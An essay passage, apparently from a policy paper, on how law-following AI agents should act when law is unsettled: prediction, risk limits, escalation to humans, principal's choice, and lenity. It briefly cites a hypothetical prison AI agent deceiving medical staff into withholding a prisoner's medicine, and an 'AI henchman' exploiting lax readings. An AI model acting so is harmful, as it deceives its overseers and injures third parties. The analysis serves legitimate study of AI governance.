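O'Keefe and colleagues think the most important practical limit of predicting court rulings may be that many legal rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. For example, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires the president to withdraw US forces from hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay. In 2011, the Obama administration continued air strikes in Libya past 60 days, arguing that such a restricted operation didn't count as "hostilities". Members of Congress sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case because they had no standing.

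An agent scheduling air strikes after the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit has passed could be almost certain that no court would order it to stop. If it treated that as permission, the limit would have no effect.

A defender of the policy can answer that the agent should predict how a court would rule if it had to decide the question. This works well for minor private matters. Hardly anybody sues a shop for keeping purchase records a month too long, but courts decide enough similar disputes for the agent to base a prediction on. With the War Powers Resolution, the agent has little to base a prediction on, because judges have avoided the question for decades. An honest agent's estimate of how a court would rule might stay close to 50 percent.

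The agent could instead predict how some body other than a court would rule. Within the executive branch, the natural choice is the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other departments generally treat as binding. But the office advises the president, whose power these rules are supposed to limit, and an agent that followed it in 2002 would have accepted its memo on torture. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring government agents to reject the president's interpretations would intrude on his authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

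Predicting court rulings is attractive because it makes the agent defer to an independent human authority, but the only authority that ever decides these questions may be the one the agent is supposed to restrain.

### What a 51 percent estimate permits

An agent that acts on the more likely ruling needs only a 51 percent chance that an act is legal. Even if its estimates are accurate, it will break the law in nearly half of the cases where it relies on such a figure. That error rate may be tolerable when handling purchase records, but not when destroying a customer's evidence. The agent's decision could also depend on a difference of two percentage points, which is smaller than anyone can estimate.

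The obvious remedy is to accept less risk when a mistake would do more harm. A developer might let the agent proceed at anything below a 50 percent chance of illegality when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, but stop it at 10 percent when somebody could lose a home and at 1 percent when somebody could die. The shop whose statute allowed it to keep records for "a reasonable time" would delete them after six months under the 50 percent limit and after five under the 10 percent limit. The closer the limit is to zero, the more the agent behaves like one following the cautious-reading policy.

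An agent that weighs risks in this way differs from the "AI henchman" that O'Keefe and colleagues warn about, because it considers the harm to everybody and ignores the chance of escaping detection. The difference will last only if someone other than the principal sets the limits, since a principal who could set them would often choose 50 percent for everything.

Limits of this kind don't help when every option may be illegal. Suppose the Idaho hospital's agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that booking the abortion is illegal and a 40 percent chance that withholding it is. Both exceed a 10 percent limit. The agent could still choose the option less likely to be illegal, which the cautious-reading policy gives it no way to do, but a ten-point difference is a weak basis for a decision that could result in a woman losing her uterus. The agent would also have to weigh the harm each option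 could cause.

### When the ruling doesn't last

In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the appeals court threw out the trial judge's injunction within five months. The Supreme Court has also reversed itself quickly. In February 1870 it held that Congress couldn't make people accept paper money for debts they were already owed. In May 1871, after two new justices had joined, it held the opposite.

An agent can reduce the problem by predicting which ruling is likely to survive appeal, but it must still obey any court order addressed to its principal.

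An agent can also update its predictions promptly, which human courts have sometimes failed to do. In 2009, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania predicted that the state's Supreme Court would adopt a newer set of rules on defective products. Clerkin recounts that although the state court passed up several chances to adopt the rules, the federal court kept applying its prediction until the state court expressly declined to adopt them in 2014. According to Bayer (2009), federal appeals courts also disagree about whether to abandon such a prediction when a state's intermediate appeals court contradicts it. An agent has less reason to keep a contradicted prediction, since it can check for new rulings every time it acts.

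Updating doesn't protect the agent's past acts. US courts generally apply a new civil ruling to past conduct, so an act that was probably legal when the agent did it may turn out to have been illegal. Criminal defendants have more protection. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the Supreme Court reversed the trespass convictions of two Black students who had stayed at a lunch counter after being told to leave, because South Carolina's courts had unforeseeably stretched the statute. A dated record of the agent's forecast and reasons would help its principal show that a later ruling was also unforeseeable.

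A wrong prediction can also do permanent harm to the other side. Gerda DeWeerth sued in federal court to recover a Monet that had disappeared in Germany in 1945. In 1987, the Second Circuit predicted that New York's highest court would require owners of stolen art to search for it diligently, found that she hadn't, and ruled against her. In 1991, New York's highest court rejected any such requirement. DeWeerth asked to have her case reopened, but the Second Circuit refused in order to keep its judgments final. In 1987, it could have used an existing procedure to ask New York's highest court the question instead of predicting the answer.

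## Stopping and asking a human

In the case of the stolen Monet, the Second Circuit could have used certification, a procedure in which a federal court asks a state's highest court what the state's law is. Nearly every state allows it in some form. Under a 1995 model statute, the federal court writes out the question and the relevant facts, and the state court may reword the question. The state court may answer only if the answer could decide an issue in the case and no existing statute or ruling settles the question. The federal court then applies that answer instead of its own guess.

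An agent following the escalation policy does something similar when it asks a human about an act of doubtful legality. But New York's highest court would have settled the matter by answering, because its answer is New York law. The human who answers an agent rarely has that power. A manager can approve an act that a court later finds illegal, so the case for asking can't rest on humans knowing whether the act is legal.

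### Why a person should decide

If Hart is right that judges make a little new law when they settle an open question, then an agent that picks a reading and acts on it also makes a little law for the people it affects, until a court rules on the question. O'Keefe and colleagues note that legal rules can embody choices about distribution, for instance between consumers and corporations, and ask how a law-following agent should resolve them. When the lender's agent finds two defensible readings of the privacy statute, picking one means deciding whether the lender or the borrower bears the risk of a mistake, and skill at reading statutes doesn't qualify the agent to decide that.

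A loan officer may be no wiser than the agent, but other people can hold her to account, and she knows this when she answers. The borrower can complain about her by name, her employer can fire her, and if she is a lawyer the bar can discipline her. Asking also restores some of the variety lost when a thousand copies of one agent adopt the same reading of the law, since a hundred managers will not all give the same answer.

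The argument is weaker if Dworkin or Capps is right that unsettled legal questions have right answers, because finding a right answer takes skill more than choice. Even then, someone has to bear the risk of being wrong as long as nobody can show which answer is right.

*When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes a broader version of this idea, "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation deliberately withholds AI assistance in certain situations so that people decide without it. The organisation sets the criteria in advance, such as how uncertain the system is, how expert its user is, and what professional rules apply. A law firm might allow ChatGPT for internal research but not for dealing with clients. Setting criteria in advance would also help with unsettled law. If a company lists subjects, such as destroying records, on which its agent must always stop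 when it finds a legal doubt, an impatient employee is less likely to talk the agent out of stopping.

### Whom to ask

The user is the easiest person to ask and often knows the facts best. But an employee who tells an agent to clear out old emails may not know that an angry customer has since hired a lawyer, and the company's legal department might. So it is often better to ask the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent.

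A lawyer can judge whether a reading of the law is defensible, and she owes professional duties that a manager doesn't. Relying on her advice in good faith can also help defend against some US charges that require a wilful violation, if the client told her all the important facts before acting.

The developer sees the same question from many customers and could answer it once for all of them. But it knows the least about each customer's facts, and one company would be deciding what an unsettled statute means for everyone who uses its agents.

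Some regulators answer questions in advance. A US taxpayer can pay the Internal Revenue Service for a private letter ruling on a planned transaction, and the service will generally honour it for that taxpayer. Advance rulings like this are the closest equivalent to a certified question, but they take months and exist in only a few fields. The agent shouldn't write to a regulator on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says they must not act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Telling a regulator without the principal's consent that the principal is considering a doubtful transaction would come close to whistleblowing.

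All of these people may have something to gain from the lax reading. Bhatt and Sargeant warn that managers and employees can have different motives from the organisation's owners. If the loan officer earns a bonus for each deal with the insurer, asking her is a weak safeguard. Whom the agent asks should depend on who would be hurt by a wrong answer. If it would hurt only the user, the agent can ask the user, which amounts to letting the principal choose. If it would hurt a borrower or a customer, approval should have to come from someone whose pay doesn't depend on the act going ahead, though anyone involved could say no.

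Search warrants already work roughly like this. A police officer who wants to search a house must normally persuade a judge, who gains nothing from the arrest. AI agents working for the government need this arrangement most. The lawyers who wrote the 2002 memo on torture were well qualified, but they worked for the administration that wanted the answer they gave. In the immigration case, a supervisor in the department that is holding the man isn't neutral either.

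The agent must also not ask one person after another until somebody agrees. Every new request should include the earlier answers, and a refusal should stand until the facts or the law change.

### What the question should contain

If an agent asks only "May I delete these emails?", almost anybody will say yes. The agent should describe the planned act and the facts, including the unwelcome ones, and give each plausible reading of the law with the best authority for it. For each reading, it should say who would be harmed if that reading is right and whether anyone could undo the harm. It should also say how long the decision can wait and what it will do if it gets no reply. For the emails, a short paragraph on the customer's letter, the duty to keep records and the cost of another month's storage would be enough.

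Farnsworth and colleagues found that law students' preferences were much more closely correlated with their own readings of a statute than with their predictions of how ordinary people would read it. So the agent should ask the human how a court would probably read the statute before asking whether she wants to go ahead.

It is less obvious whether the agent should show its own estimate. Bhatt and Sargeant think showing people a system's uncertain predictions would probably make their decisions worse. If the agent reports a 70 percent chance that the act is legal, the reviewer may adopt that figure as her own opinion. The agent could ask for her view before showing its estimate, which takes longer but gives two judgements instead of one.

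The human's answer should cover only the particular act and facts. OpenAI's 2025 document suggests recording the limits of an agent's authority in a semi-structured form, with fields for permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. A legal approval could similarly record who gave it, which reading of the law they accepted, and when it expires.

### While the agent waits

While it waits for a human's answer, the agent can finish everything that doesn't depend on that answer and choose a temporary step that leaves both options open. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a model asked to delete old promotional emails suggests archiving them instead, so that the user can get them back. Leaving a doubtful deduction off a tax return can also be reversed, since a US taxpayer generally has three years to amend the return and claim a refund.

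In the Idaho hospital, waiting is itself dangerous. The doctor who asked for the booking is already there, so the agent should contact the hospital's lawyer at once and hold an operating room in the meantime. It would be better still for the hospital to ask its lawyers before any such patient arrives and tell the agent what they said. Companies can ask their lawyers many other foreseeable questions in advance too.

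Sometimes nobody answers the agent's question. OpenAI's 2025 rules require a shutdown timer for every agreed task, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. Treating silence as a no works for deleting emails, since otherwise a manager could get what she wants by ignoring her messages, and nobody would have taken responsibility for the decision. But if no officer replies about the man in detention, treating silence as a refusal to release him means he stays detained. Somebody has to set the default for such cases beforehand, and that person is deciding whose loss matters more, a decision the policy was meant to leave to a human who knows the case.

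### How many people it would take

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes 500 actions a day. If the agents flag a share *f* of those actions as legally doubtful, each review takes *m* minutes, and a reviewer can do six hours of careful review a day, the company needs

*staff = 500,000 × f × m / 360*.

The table gives the result, rounded up.

| Share of actions flagged | 2 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
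|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 14 | 84 |
| 1% | 28 | 139 | 834 |
| 5% | 139 | 695 | 4,167 |

In two minutes a person can read the question and click, in ten they can give it some thought, and in an hour a lawyer can look something up. At 1 percent and an hour per question, the company would need almost one lawyer per agent. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that consulting human lawyers on every legal question would "dramatically decrease" an agent's efficiency, and that law-following agents would be much less attractive if following the law imposed a large and unavoidable cost. Customers would presumably turn to agents that don't ask.

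Stopping to ask also delays the work. In a forty-step task with a one-in-twenty chance of doubt at each step, the agent will stop twice on average. If each answer takes half a working day, a job that the agent could finish in ten minutes takes a full working day.

A company under this pressure will probably choose the two-minute column, and reviewers working at that pace stop reading. OpenAI's 2025 document warns that asking for too many confirmations could train users to approve everything automatically, and Bhatt and Sargeant observe that even partial automation can make people complacent. False alarms add to the complacency. If the law is unsettled for one action in 1,000, and the agents flag one in 100 to catch them all, nine out of ten questions will be about actions for which the law is settled. A reviewer who has approved forty in a row will probably approve the next one too.

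Grouping actions that raise the same legal question helps a great deal. Suppose the 5,000 actions flagged each day at the 1 percent rate raise only 50 different legal questions. A lawyer could spend three hours on each question, and a clerk could spend a minute checking that each action fits the lawyer's answer. That is about 233 hours of work, or 39 people instead of 139, and each question gets far more thought. But one lawyer's mistake now affects about a hundred actions, and some of the variety that made asking attractive is lost. Grouping still seems better, at least where a mistake is reversible. The worst and least reversible acts could be reviewed individually.

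All these figures assume that the agents flag the right actions, and whether current models notice when they should stop is a separate question.

### When the human doesn't know either

A lawyer can find the town's rule on beekeeping, but when the law itself is unsettled, she may have read the same cases as the agent and be just as unsure. In 2016, either the agent or a lawyer in Washington, D.C., could have told a client that the appeals courts were split four to three on misusing a valid login and that the local one hadn't ruled.

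Suppose the lender's agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that sharing the hospital debts is illegal. Sharing them illegally would do $10,000 of harm, and withholding them when sharing was legal would cost the lender $2,000. The expected cost of sharing is $3,000 and that of withholding is $1,400, so the agent should withhold. A lawyer who knew the answer for certain would remove the whole risk, so it would be worth paying her up to $1,400. If the lawyer also estimated 30 percent, the agent's decision would stay the same and her fee would be wasted. An AI system usually hands an uncertain case to a human because the human is more likely to get it right, but this lawyer is no more likely to do so than the agent.

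But the calculation treats all the money as if it belonged to one person. The harm would fall on the borrower, and the $2,000 would come from the lender. If the agent asks the borrower for permission to share her records and she agrees, the sharing may well become legal under either reading. Even where consent doesn't change the law, a person who knowingly accepts a risk to herself has less to complain about than one who never heard of it. Getting that consent is probably the best that asking can achieve on an open question, but the agent has to ask the person at risk, and most designs have it ask its principal.

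Asking also leaves a record of what the principal knew and why it went ahead. The record can help a principal who acted in good faith, and it gives anyone who was harmed something to contest. It can also hurt the principal, because many offences require knowledge or wilfulness, and a manager who has read a warning that the act may be illegal will find it hard to plead ignorance. A company might therefore prefer an agent that never asks. The rule in *Global-Tech* against deliberate blindness may apply to a company that switched off the questions for this reason, though a prosecutor would have to prove the reason. Lawmakers who want agents to ask might have to make not asking at least as legally risky for the company as asking.

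Having a named person answer for the decision is likewise useful only if she had a fair chance to make it. Bhatt and Sargeant describe a lawsuit over a fatal crash in which jurors didn't blame Tesla's Autopilot, because Tesla had told drivers to keep full control of the car. Like that driver, a reviewer with 180 questions a day and two minutes for each could be blamed for mistakes that the company's staffing made almost certain. Bhatt and Sargeant also point out that under European data-protection law a decision counts as fully automated if the human involved can't influence the outcome. A similar test for legal approvals would be sensible, and a company that gave its reviewers two minutes per question would probably fail it.

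Lastly, asking a human delays the action, which helps only if the law is about to become clearer or someone uses the delay to clarify it. The Supreme Court took fourteen months to decide *Van Buren* after agreeing to hear it, and a company could reasonably have put off a doubtful search for that long. On the call-recording question, the wait has no obvious end. The federal trial judges who disagree about California's privacy act can't certify the question to California's Supreme Court, which accepts such questions from federal appeals courts but not from trial courts.

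### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI has told its models to obey the law since it first published the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, said that the model should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the next major version forbade the assistant from directly taking illegal actions. By October 2025 the rule told the assistant to operate within "applicable legal constraints", which might depend on where the developer and the user are. Most of the rest of that rule concerns what a model must tell users when local law makes it leave something out of a reply. None of the three wordings covers an act that may or may not be illegal.

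The 2025 document covers unclear instructions in much more detail. If an agent isn't sure what its user wants, it should ask where appropriate and avoid losses that it can't reverse. If it remains unsure about trade-offs such as cost against speed, it should make assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible possibilities. Applied to an unclear statute, this guidance would have the agent ask a human and fall back on the cautious reading. But OpenAI didn't write it for that purpose, and it fails in the Idaho emergency, where no option is acceptable on every reading. The document's default when two of its highest-level rules conflict is inaction, which wouldn't help the patient either.

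OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it now includes explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and clearer directions on authorisation, but none of the changes it lists concerns unclear law. Thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reports that the new text puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law as a purpose of the highest-level rules, but that users can now override the rule about limiting side effects. An impatient user may therefore be able to override some of the caution that makes an agent stop before an irreversible act.

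The new examples don't fill the gap. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family, and has to admit failure and ask whether the user will pay. Few people would dispute that answer. thezvi complains that many of the new examples are like this. Their answers already follow from several principles, so they teach the model little about hard cases. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI also admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

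Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Under the constitution, Claude should act as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws, and should weigh the rule of law among many values. The constitution treats professional conscience as a backstop where the letter of the law would permit something catastrophic, but this doesn't cover cases where the meaning of the law is unsettled.

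The constitution's advice on long tasks comes closer to an escalation policy. Since waiting for a human can take a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask someone a question, or to keep its choices reversible, while it continues working. It adds that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. This advice would serve the company with the old emails well. It gives the lender's agent less guidance, because conscientious lawyers faced with two defensible readings respond differently. Some advise against the act, some predict what a court would say, and some explain the risk and let the client decide.

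## Letting the principal choose among plausible readings

Under the principal's-choice policy, an agent would act roughly like a lawyer who explains the risk and leaves the decision to her client. The lender's agent, for example, would explain both readings of the privacy statute, and the lender could choose the one that lets it share the borrower's hospital debts.

The decision belongs to the principal even though she has something to gain from it, and one decision can cover all similar cases. Similarly, under the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, a client can authorise specific action in advance, and the lawyer may rely on that authorisation until the client revokes it or circumstances materially change.

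The principal must actually make the choice, though. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and asks when the agent would have to inform her or get her consent. If the agent adopts a lax reading of consumer law because that reading earns more, she hasn't chosen it and may not know it exists. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, want AI agents to explain themselves before they act, so that users can correct or stop them. To let the principal choose, the explanation would have to list the plausible readings and what would happen if the chosen one turned out to be wrong.

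### Why the choice might belong to the principal

A person doesn't need a court's permission to do something that may be legal. A woman who thinks a licensing rule doesn't cover her market stall can open it, argue the point before a judge if the town fines her, and pay the fine if she loses. An agent that refuses to order her stock until the question is settled limits a freedom the law leaves her. She could still order the stock by hand, which is a small burden today but would be a large one if agents did most commercial work. She also couldn't appeal the developer's reading of the rule, as she could a judge's ruling.

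American lawyers' professional rules protect this liberty explicitly. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules that states adopt with their own changes. Rule 1.2(d), quoted in *The Lawyer's Obligation to Avoid Counselling or Assisting in a Crime* (Alonso and Helfer, 2020), forbids a lawyer to help with "conduct that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent", but lets her help a client make a good-faith effort to find out what the law means. Minnesota adopted the rule in the same words, and according to the official comment there, finding out may require disobeying a statute or the government's interpretation of it. When a question is unsettled, the lawyer doesn't know that the conduct is criminal, so she may generally assist.

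Under Rule 3.1, which *The Ethical Prohibition Against Pursuing Frivolous Claims and Lawyers' Duty to Investigate* quotes in full, a lawyer's arguments in court need a basis in law and fact that isn't frivolous. A good-faith argument for changing existing law is enough. The Minnesota Legislature's comment on its version of the rule explains that the law "is not always clear and never is static".

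Rule 1.2(d) is the better guide for an agent. The low bar in Rule 3.1 is safe because an opposing lawyer will attack a weak argument and a judge will reject it before anybody acts on it. When the lender's agent sends the hospital debts to an insurer, no opponent gets a chance to object first. But even Rule 1.2(d) covers only crime and fraud, so a developer who also wants its agent to avoid, say, negligence has to add that requirement.

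Neither rule lets a client choose the facts. The ABA advised in 2020 that a lawyer must inquire further if the facts she knows make it highly probable that her client wants help with a crime or fraud. Likewise, an agent should let its principal choose among plausible readings of "reasonable time" in a statute on purchase records, but not decide how old the records are.

The law of agency supports the policy less clearly. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that agents owe obedience only to lawful instructions, and they quote a legal encyclopedia under which an agent needn't follow instructions that "may" expose the agent to sanctions. A bookkeeper can therefore protect herself by refusing a doubtful instruction. An AI agent has nothing of its own to protect, so it seems to have less reason to refuse. But when a bookkeeper refuses out of fear for herself, she also protects other people.

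### How plausible a reading has to be: the tax scale

US tax law has the best-developed answer to how strong a reading must be before somebody may act on it. Taxpayers must apply an unclear code to their own affairs every year. If a court later rejects a taxpayer's reading, she owes the missing tax with interest, and whether she also owes a penalty depends on how strong her reading was. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial understatement of income tax* sets that penalty at 20 percent of the underpaid tax. For an individual, it generally applies once the shortfall exceeds $5,000 or 10 percent of the correct tax, whichever is greater.

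| Standard | What the reading needs | Probability that practitioners commonly attach | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | Reasonable support in at least one recognised legal authority | About 20% | No penalty if the taxpayer discloses the position |
| Substantial authority | Support that is substantial compared with the weight of contrary authority | About 40% | No penalty, even without disclosure |
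| More likely than not | A better than even chance that a court would uphold it | Over 50% | Required, on top of substantial authority, for an individual's tax shelter |

Only the last figure comes from the regulations; the others are lawyers' conventions, and practitioners differ on them by several points. Tax lawyers write "should" and "will" opinions for positions above these levels, and usually put them at around 75 and 95 percent.

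Under an older regulation, a position that was "arguable but fairly unlikely to prevail in court" met the lowest standard, reasonable basis, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) excludes one that is "merely arguable". A reading that a competent lawyer could defend in good faith may be merely arguable, so an agent that offered its principal every plausible reading would offer some that tax law would penalise even after full disclosure.

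The tax regulations also deal with a principal who manufactures doubt. Opinions by tax professionals and articles in legal journals don't count as authority, although the statutes and cases they cite may, so a dozen AI-written memos would add nothing by themselves. Substantial authority doesn't depend on the taxpayer's own belief or on the chance that nobody will audit her return. Both sides of a question can have substantial authority, so a taxpayer may have a real choice.

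### One tax position worked through

Suppose a single woman earned $37,500 worth of cryptocurrency in 2023 by staking, which means locking up coins to help run a network and receiving new coins in return. She has $140,000 of other taxable income. In April 2024 she asks her agent to prepare her return, and she would rather pay tax when she sells the new coins than when she receives them. She owes $36,000 for 2023 if the coins are income that year and $27,000 if they aren't.

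The tax code defines income very broadly and doesn't mention staking. She can argue that new coins are like a baker's loaves, which nobody taxes until the baker sells them. But the Internal Revenue Service ruled in July 2023 that staking rewards are income as soon as the owner can dispose of them. No court had decided the question. Joshua Jarrett paid tax on his rewards and sued for a refund, but the government gave him one, and an appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because there was nothing left to decide.

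The agent weighs her argument from the statute against the Service's ruling. If the agent puts her chances at 15 percent, it should report the income. At 25 percent she has a reasonable basis, so she may leave the coins off the return if she attaches Form 8275, which discloses the position to the Service. If she won't attach the form, the agent should report the income. At 45 percent she has substantial authority and may leave the coins off without the form. If she later loses, she owes the $9,000 and interest, but no penalty. If she had neither substantial authority nor disclosed the position, she could also owe a $1,800 penalty.

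An agent following the prediction policy would report the income at 45 percent, and a cautious one would always report it. She could still pay first and then claim a refund, as Jarrett did. That would preserve her right to argue the point, though she would go without the $9,000 in the meantime. The complaint that a cautious agent takes away its principal's liberty is therefore weaker where the law lets people test a reading without acting on it.

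Tax is also an unusually favourable field for the policy because the other side is the government, which can find the position on the form, challenge it and collect the money with interest. Tax law is stricter in riskier areas. An individual with a tax shelter (an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax) must have substantial authority and reasonably believe that she would probably win, and disclosure doesn't help her. For certain transactions that taxpayers must report specially, the statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires disclosure as well as substantial authority and that belief.

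### "Best view" and "legally available" readings in government

Government lawyers have a similar dispute about how much choice to leave to the official they advise. Some think they should give the "best view" of the law, the reading they would adopt if they had to decide the question impartially. Others think a reading need only be "legally available", or respectable enough to act on even if another is better. In 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told its lawyers to give their best understanding of the law, not an advocate's defence of what the administration wanted to do.

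During the 2011 air strikes in Libya, President Obama chose between two readings of the War Powers Resolution that qualified lawyers had offered him. The New York Times reported that Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's top lawyer, and Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, thought the strikes were "hostilities" under the resolution. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, and Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, thought they weren't, and Obama adopted their view.

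Defenders of that approach can say that a president is elected to make hard decisions and shouldn't have less freedom to choose a reading than a private client. But a private client who acts on a doubtful reading usually risks a lawsuit, while courts are unlikely to test a president's reading of the War Powers Resolution. The "best view" standard seems more suitable wherever court review is unlikely, because the adviser's honesty may be the only check on the reading.

 

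President Trump's February 2025 executive order on federal agencies provides that the president and the attorney general give the executive branch its authoritative interpretations of law, and that no employee may advance a contrary one as the position of the United States. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could still require the government's AI agents to refuse to follow some of those interpretations.

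Human soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a right to refuse, though its extent is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this imperfect loyalty as a safeguard, since an aspiring dictator needs many people to go along with him. Agents that accepted every presidential reading of the law would remove that safeguard. But if an agent refused whenever it preferred a different reading, its developer's legal views would override those of an elected president. A department can find someone else when one civil servant refuses, but every copy of an agent might refuse at once.

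The obvious compromise is for AI agents to accept the president's reading if it has substantial support, and refuse it if it doesn't or if a court order forbids the act. It matters that agents measure support by the weight of statutes and cases rather than by lawyers' endorsement, because qualified lawyers endorsed the 2002 memo on torture. Congress might also frame the requirement as a limit on the software agencies may use, which would leave the president free to give the task to a person. The intrusion on his authority would then be fairly small, at least until agencies no longer employed people who could do the work.

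### When somebody else bears the risk

The argument from liability depends on principals bearing the consequences of their bad choices. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, notes that protecting third parties is a major and often overlooked aim of agency law, and that principals bear the consequences of what their agents do with authority. Where that protection fails, the principal is choosing a risk that third parties will bear.

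O'Keefe and colleagues describe a case in which liability fails completely. An AI agent running a state prison deceives the medical staff into withholding medicine that a prisoner needs to keep his sight. He can't sue the agent, because the federal civil rights statute allows suits only against a "person". The state is immune, and the staff acted on false information. A human warden could have been sued, and the state would probably have paid the damages. The agent's conduct in this example is clearly illegal, but a principal with the same immunity could also choose the laxest reading of an unclear rule without risking liability.

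Undetected harm has the same effect. Suppose the woman with the staking rewards has a 25 percent chance of being right, doesn't disclose, and faces a 2 percent chance of an audit that would raise the question. Her expected cost, ignoring interest, is 0.02 × 0.75 × $10,800, or about $160, against an immediate saving of $9,000. The borrower whose hospital debts reach an insurer is worse placed to detect the harm than the tax authorities are, because she may notice only that her premium has gone up. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the "AI henchman" to Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only for its material consequences. An agent that lets such a principal choose the reading serves him much as a henchman would.

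It isn't always obvious who the principal is, either. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who asks an airline's AI agent to book her a cheap flight. She may think of it as her agent, but it is at best the airline's, and she is a third party. If she later asks it for a refund under an unclear consumer rule, a policy of letting the principal choose would let the airline pick the reading.

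A principal will also tend to choose whichever reading suits it at the time. A landlord's agent could read "reasonable time" as two months when the landlord owes a tenant her deposit, and as one week when the tenant owes rent. Tax law limits this with a duty of consistency, which can stop a taxpayer from taking one position and then taking the opposite one when it is too late to reopen the earlier year. An agent could hold its principal to the same reading in similar cases, even when that reading costs the principal money.

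### What a defensible version would look like

A higher floor partly answers these objections. If an agent let its principal act on every reading with a 25 percent chance of being right, and its estimates were accurate, the principal would break the law in three cases out of four. Requiring something like substantial authority would reduce that to six in ten at worst. That is still a lot, and a higher floor doesn't require anyone to warn the person a mistake would harm.

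Disclosure does more, because it gives that person a chance to object. The tax form works because it goes to the party that would lose the money. The lender's equivalent would be to notify the borrower before sending the debts, with time to challenge it. The agent shouldn't send this notice secretly, but it can make the notice a condition of acting on the weaker reading. If the lender refuses to tell the borrower, it would have to accept the stricter reading.

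Some harms are too serious for either safeguard to be enough. Notice does little for a man whom an agency plans to hold without a bond hearing, based on a reading of the law that has a 40 percent chance of being right. The principal should probably not be allowed to choose the reading when acting on it could kill, imprison or permanently injure someone who hasn't agreed to the risk. The principal could still choose in many other cases, including the staking rewards, the market stall and most disputes between businesses about money.

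It's unclear whether the Idaho emergency falls within that limit. The doctor who asks the agent to book the abortion bears the risk of prosecution herself, and the patient has agreed to the operation, so the policy would have the agent book it, whereas the cautious-reading policy gives no answer. But supporters of Idaho's ban would count the fetus as a third party who never accepted the risk, and the courts haven't settled whether the law does so in such an emergency.

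## Who should bear the cost of an unclear prohibition

When a prohibition is unclear, an agent that lets its principal choose a reading leaves her free to act, while a cautious agent treats the doubt as a reason to stop. American criminal law seems to favor freedom to act, since the rule of lenity resolves ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. According to Harawa's *Reviving lenity* (2025), the rule decides who bears the risk of uncertainty in the criminal law, and for most of the Supreme Court's history the government bore it.

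### Why courts give defendants the benefit of the doubt

The classic case is *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820). A federal statute punished manslaughter on the "high seas", and prosecutors used it to charge a man with a killing aboard an American ship on a river in China. They argued that Congress could hardly have meant to leave out rivers. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that the argument had force, but he held that a river isn't the high seas and that only Congress could extend the crime.

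One of the two reasons courts give for the rule is fair warning. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), prosecutors charged a man under a statute on stolen motor vehicles for transporting a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The Supreme Court ruled for him because people ordinarily think of a vehicle as something that runs on land. Justice Holmes conceded that a criminal is unlikely to study a statute before he acts, but thought the law should still warn him in words that ordinary people understand.

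The other reason is that elected legislators, not judges, should decide what counts as a crime. Johnson's *Major-Questions Lenity* (2025) connects this with the major questions doctrine, under which a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. He finds similar reasoning in some of the Supreme Court's recent narrow readings of criminal statutes. *Van Buren* looks like an example. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025) quotes the majority's worry that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", including reading personal emails at work.

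*New Grounds for Lenity* (2025), a student note, criticizes the Court for giving regulated companies the benefit of the doubt while reading criminal statutes broadly. Case outcomes don't fully support this criticism, since the Congressional Research Service describes several recent cases in which the Court read a criminal statute narrowly. But the Court seldom gives lenity as its main reason for doing so.

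Some laws are too vague for a court to identify competing readings. Cincinnati once made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and annoy passers-by. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in 1971 because conduct that annoys one person may not annoy another. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, the government can't punish people under a law so unclear that they can't tell what it forbids or that the police can enforce it as they please. A court can sometimes uphold a vague statute by limiting it to its core, as the Supreme Court did in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) when it limited a ban on schemes to deprive others of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks.

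*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* suggests a similar doctrine for the written principles developers use to train models, some of which require only the "most acceptable" response. A developer can delete such a principle, but an agent can only estimate whether a court would strike down a statute.

### How much doubt is enough

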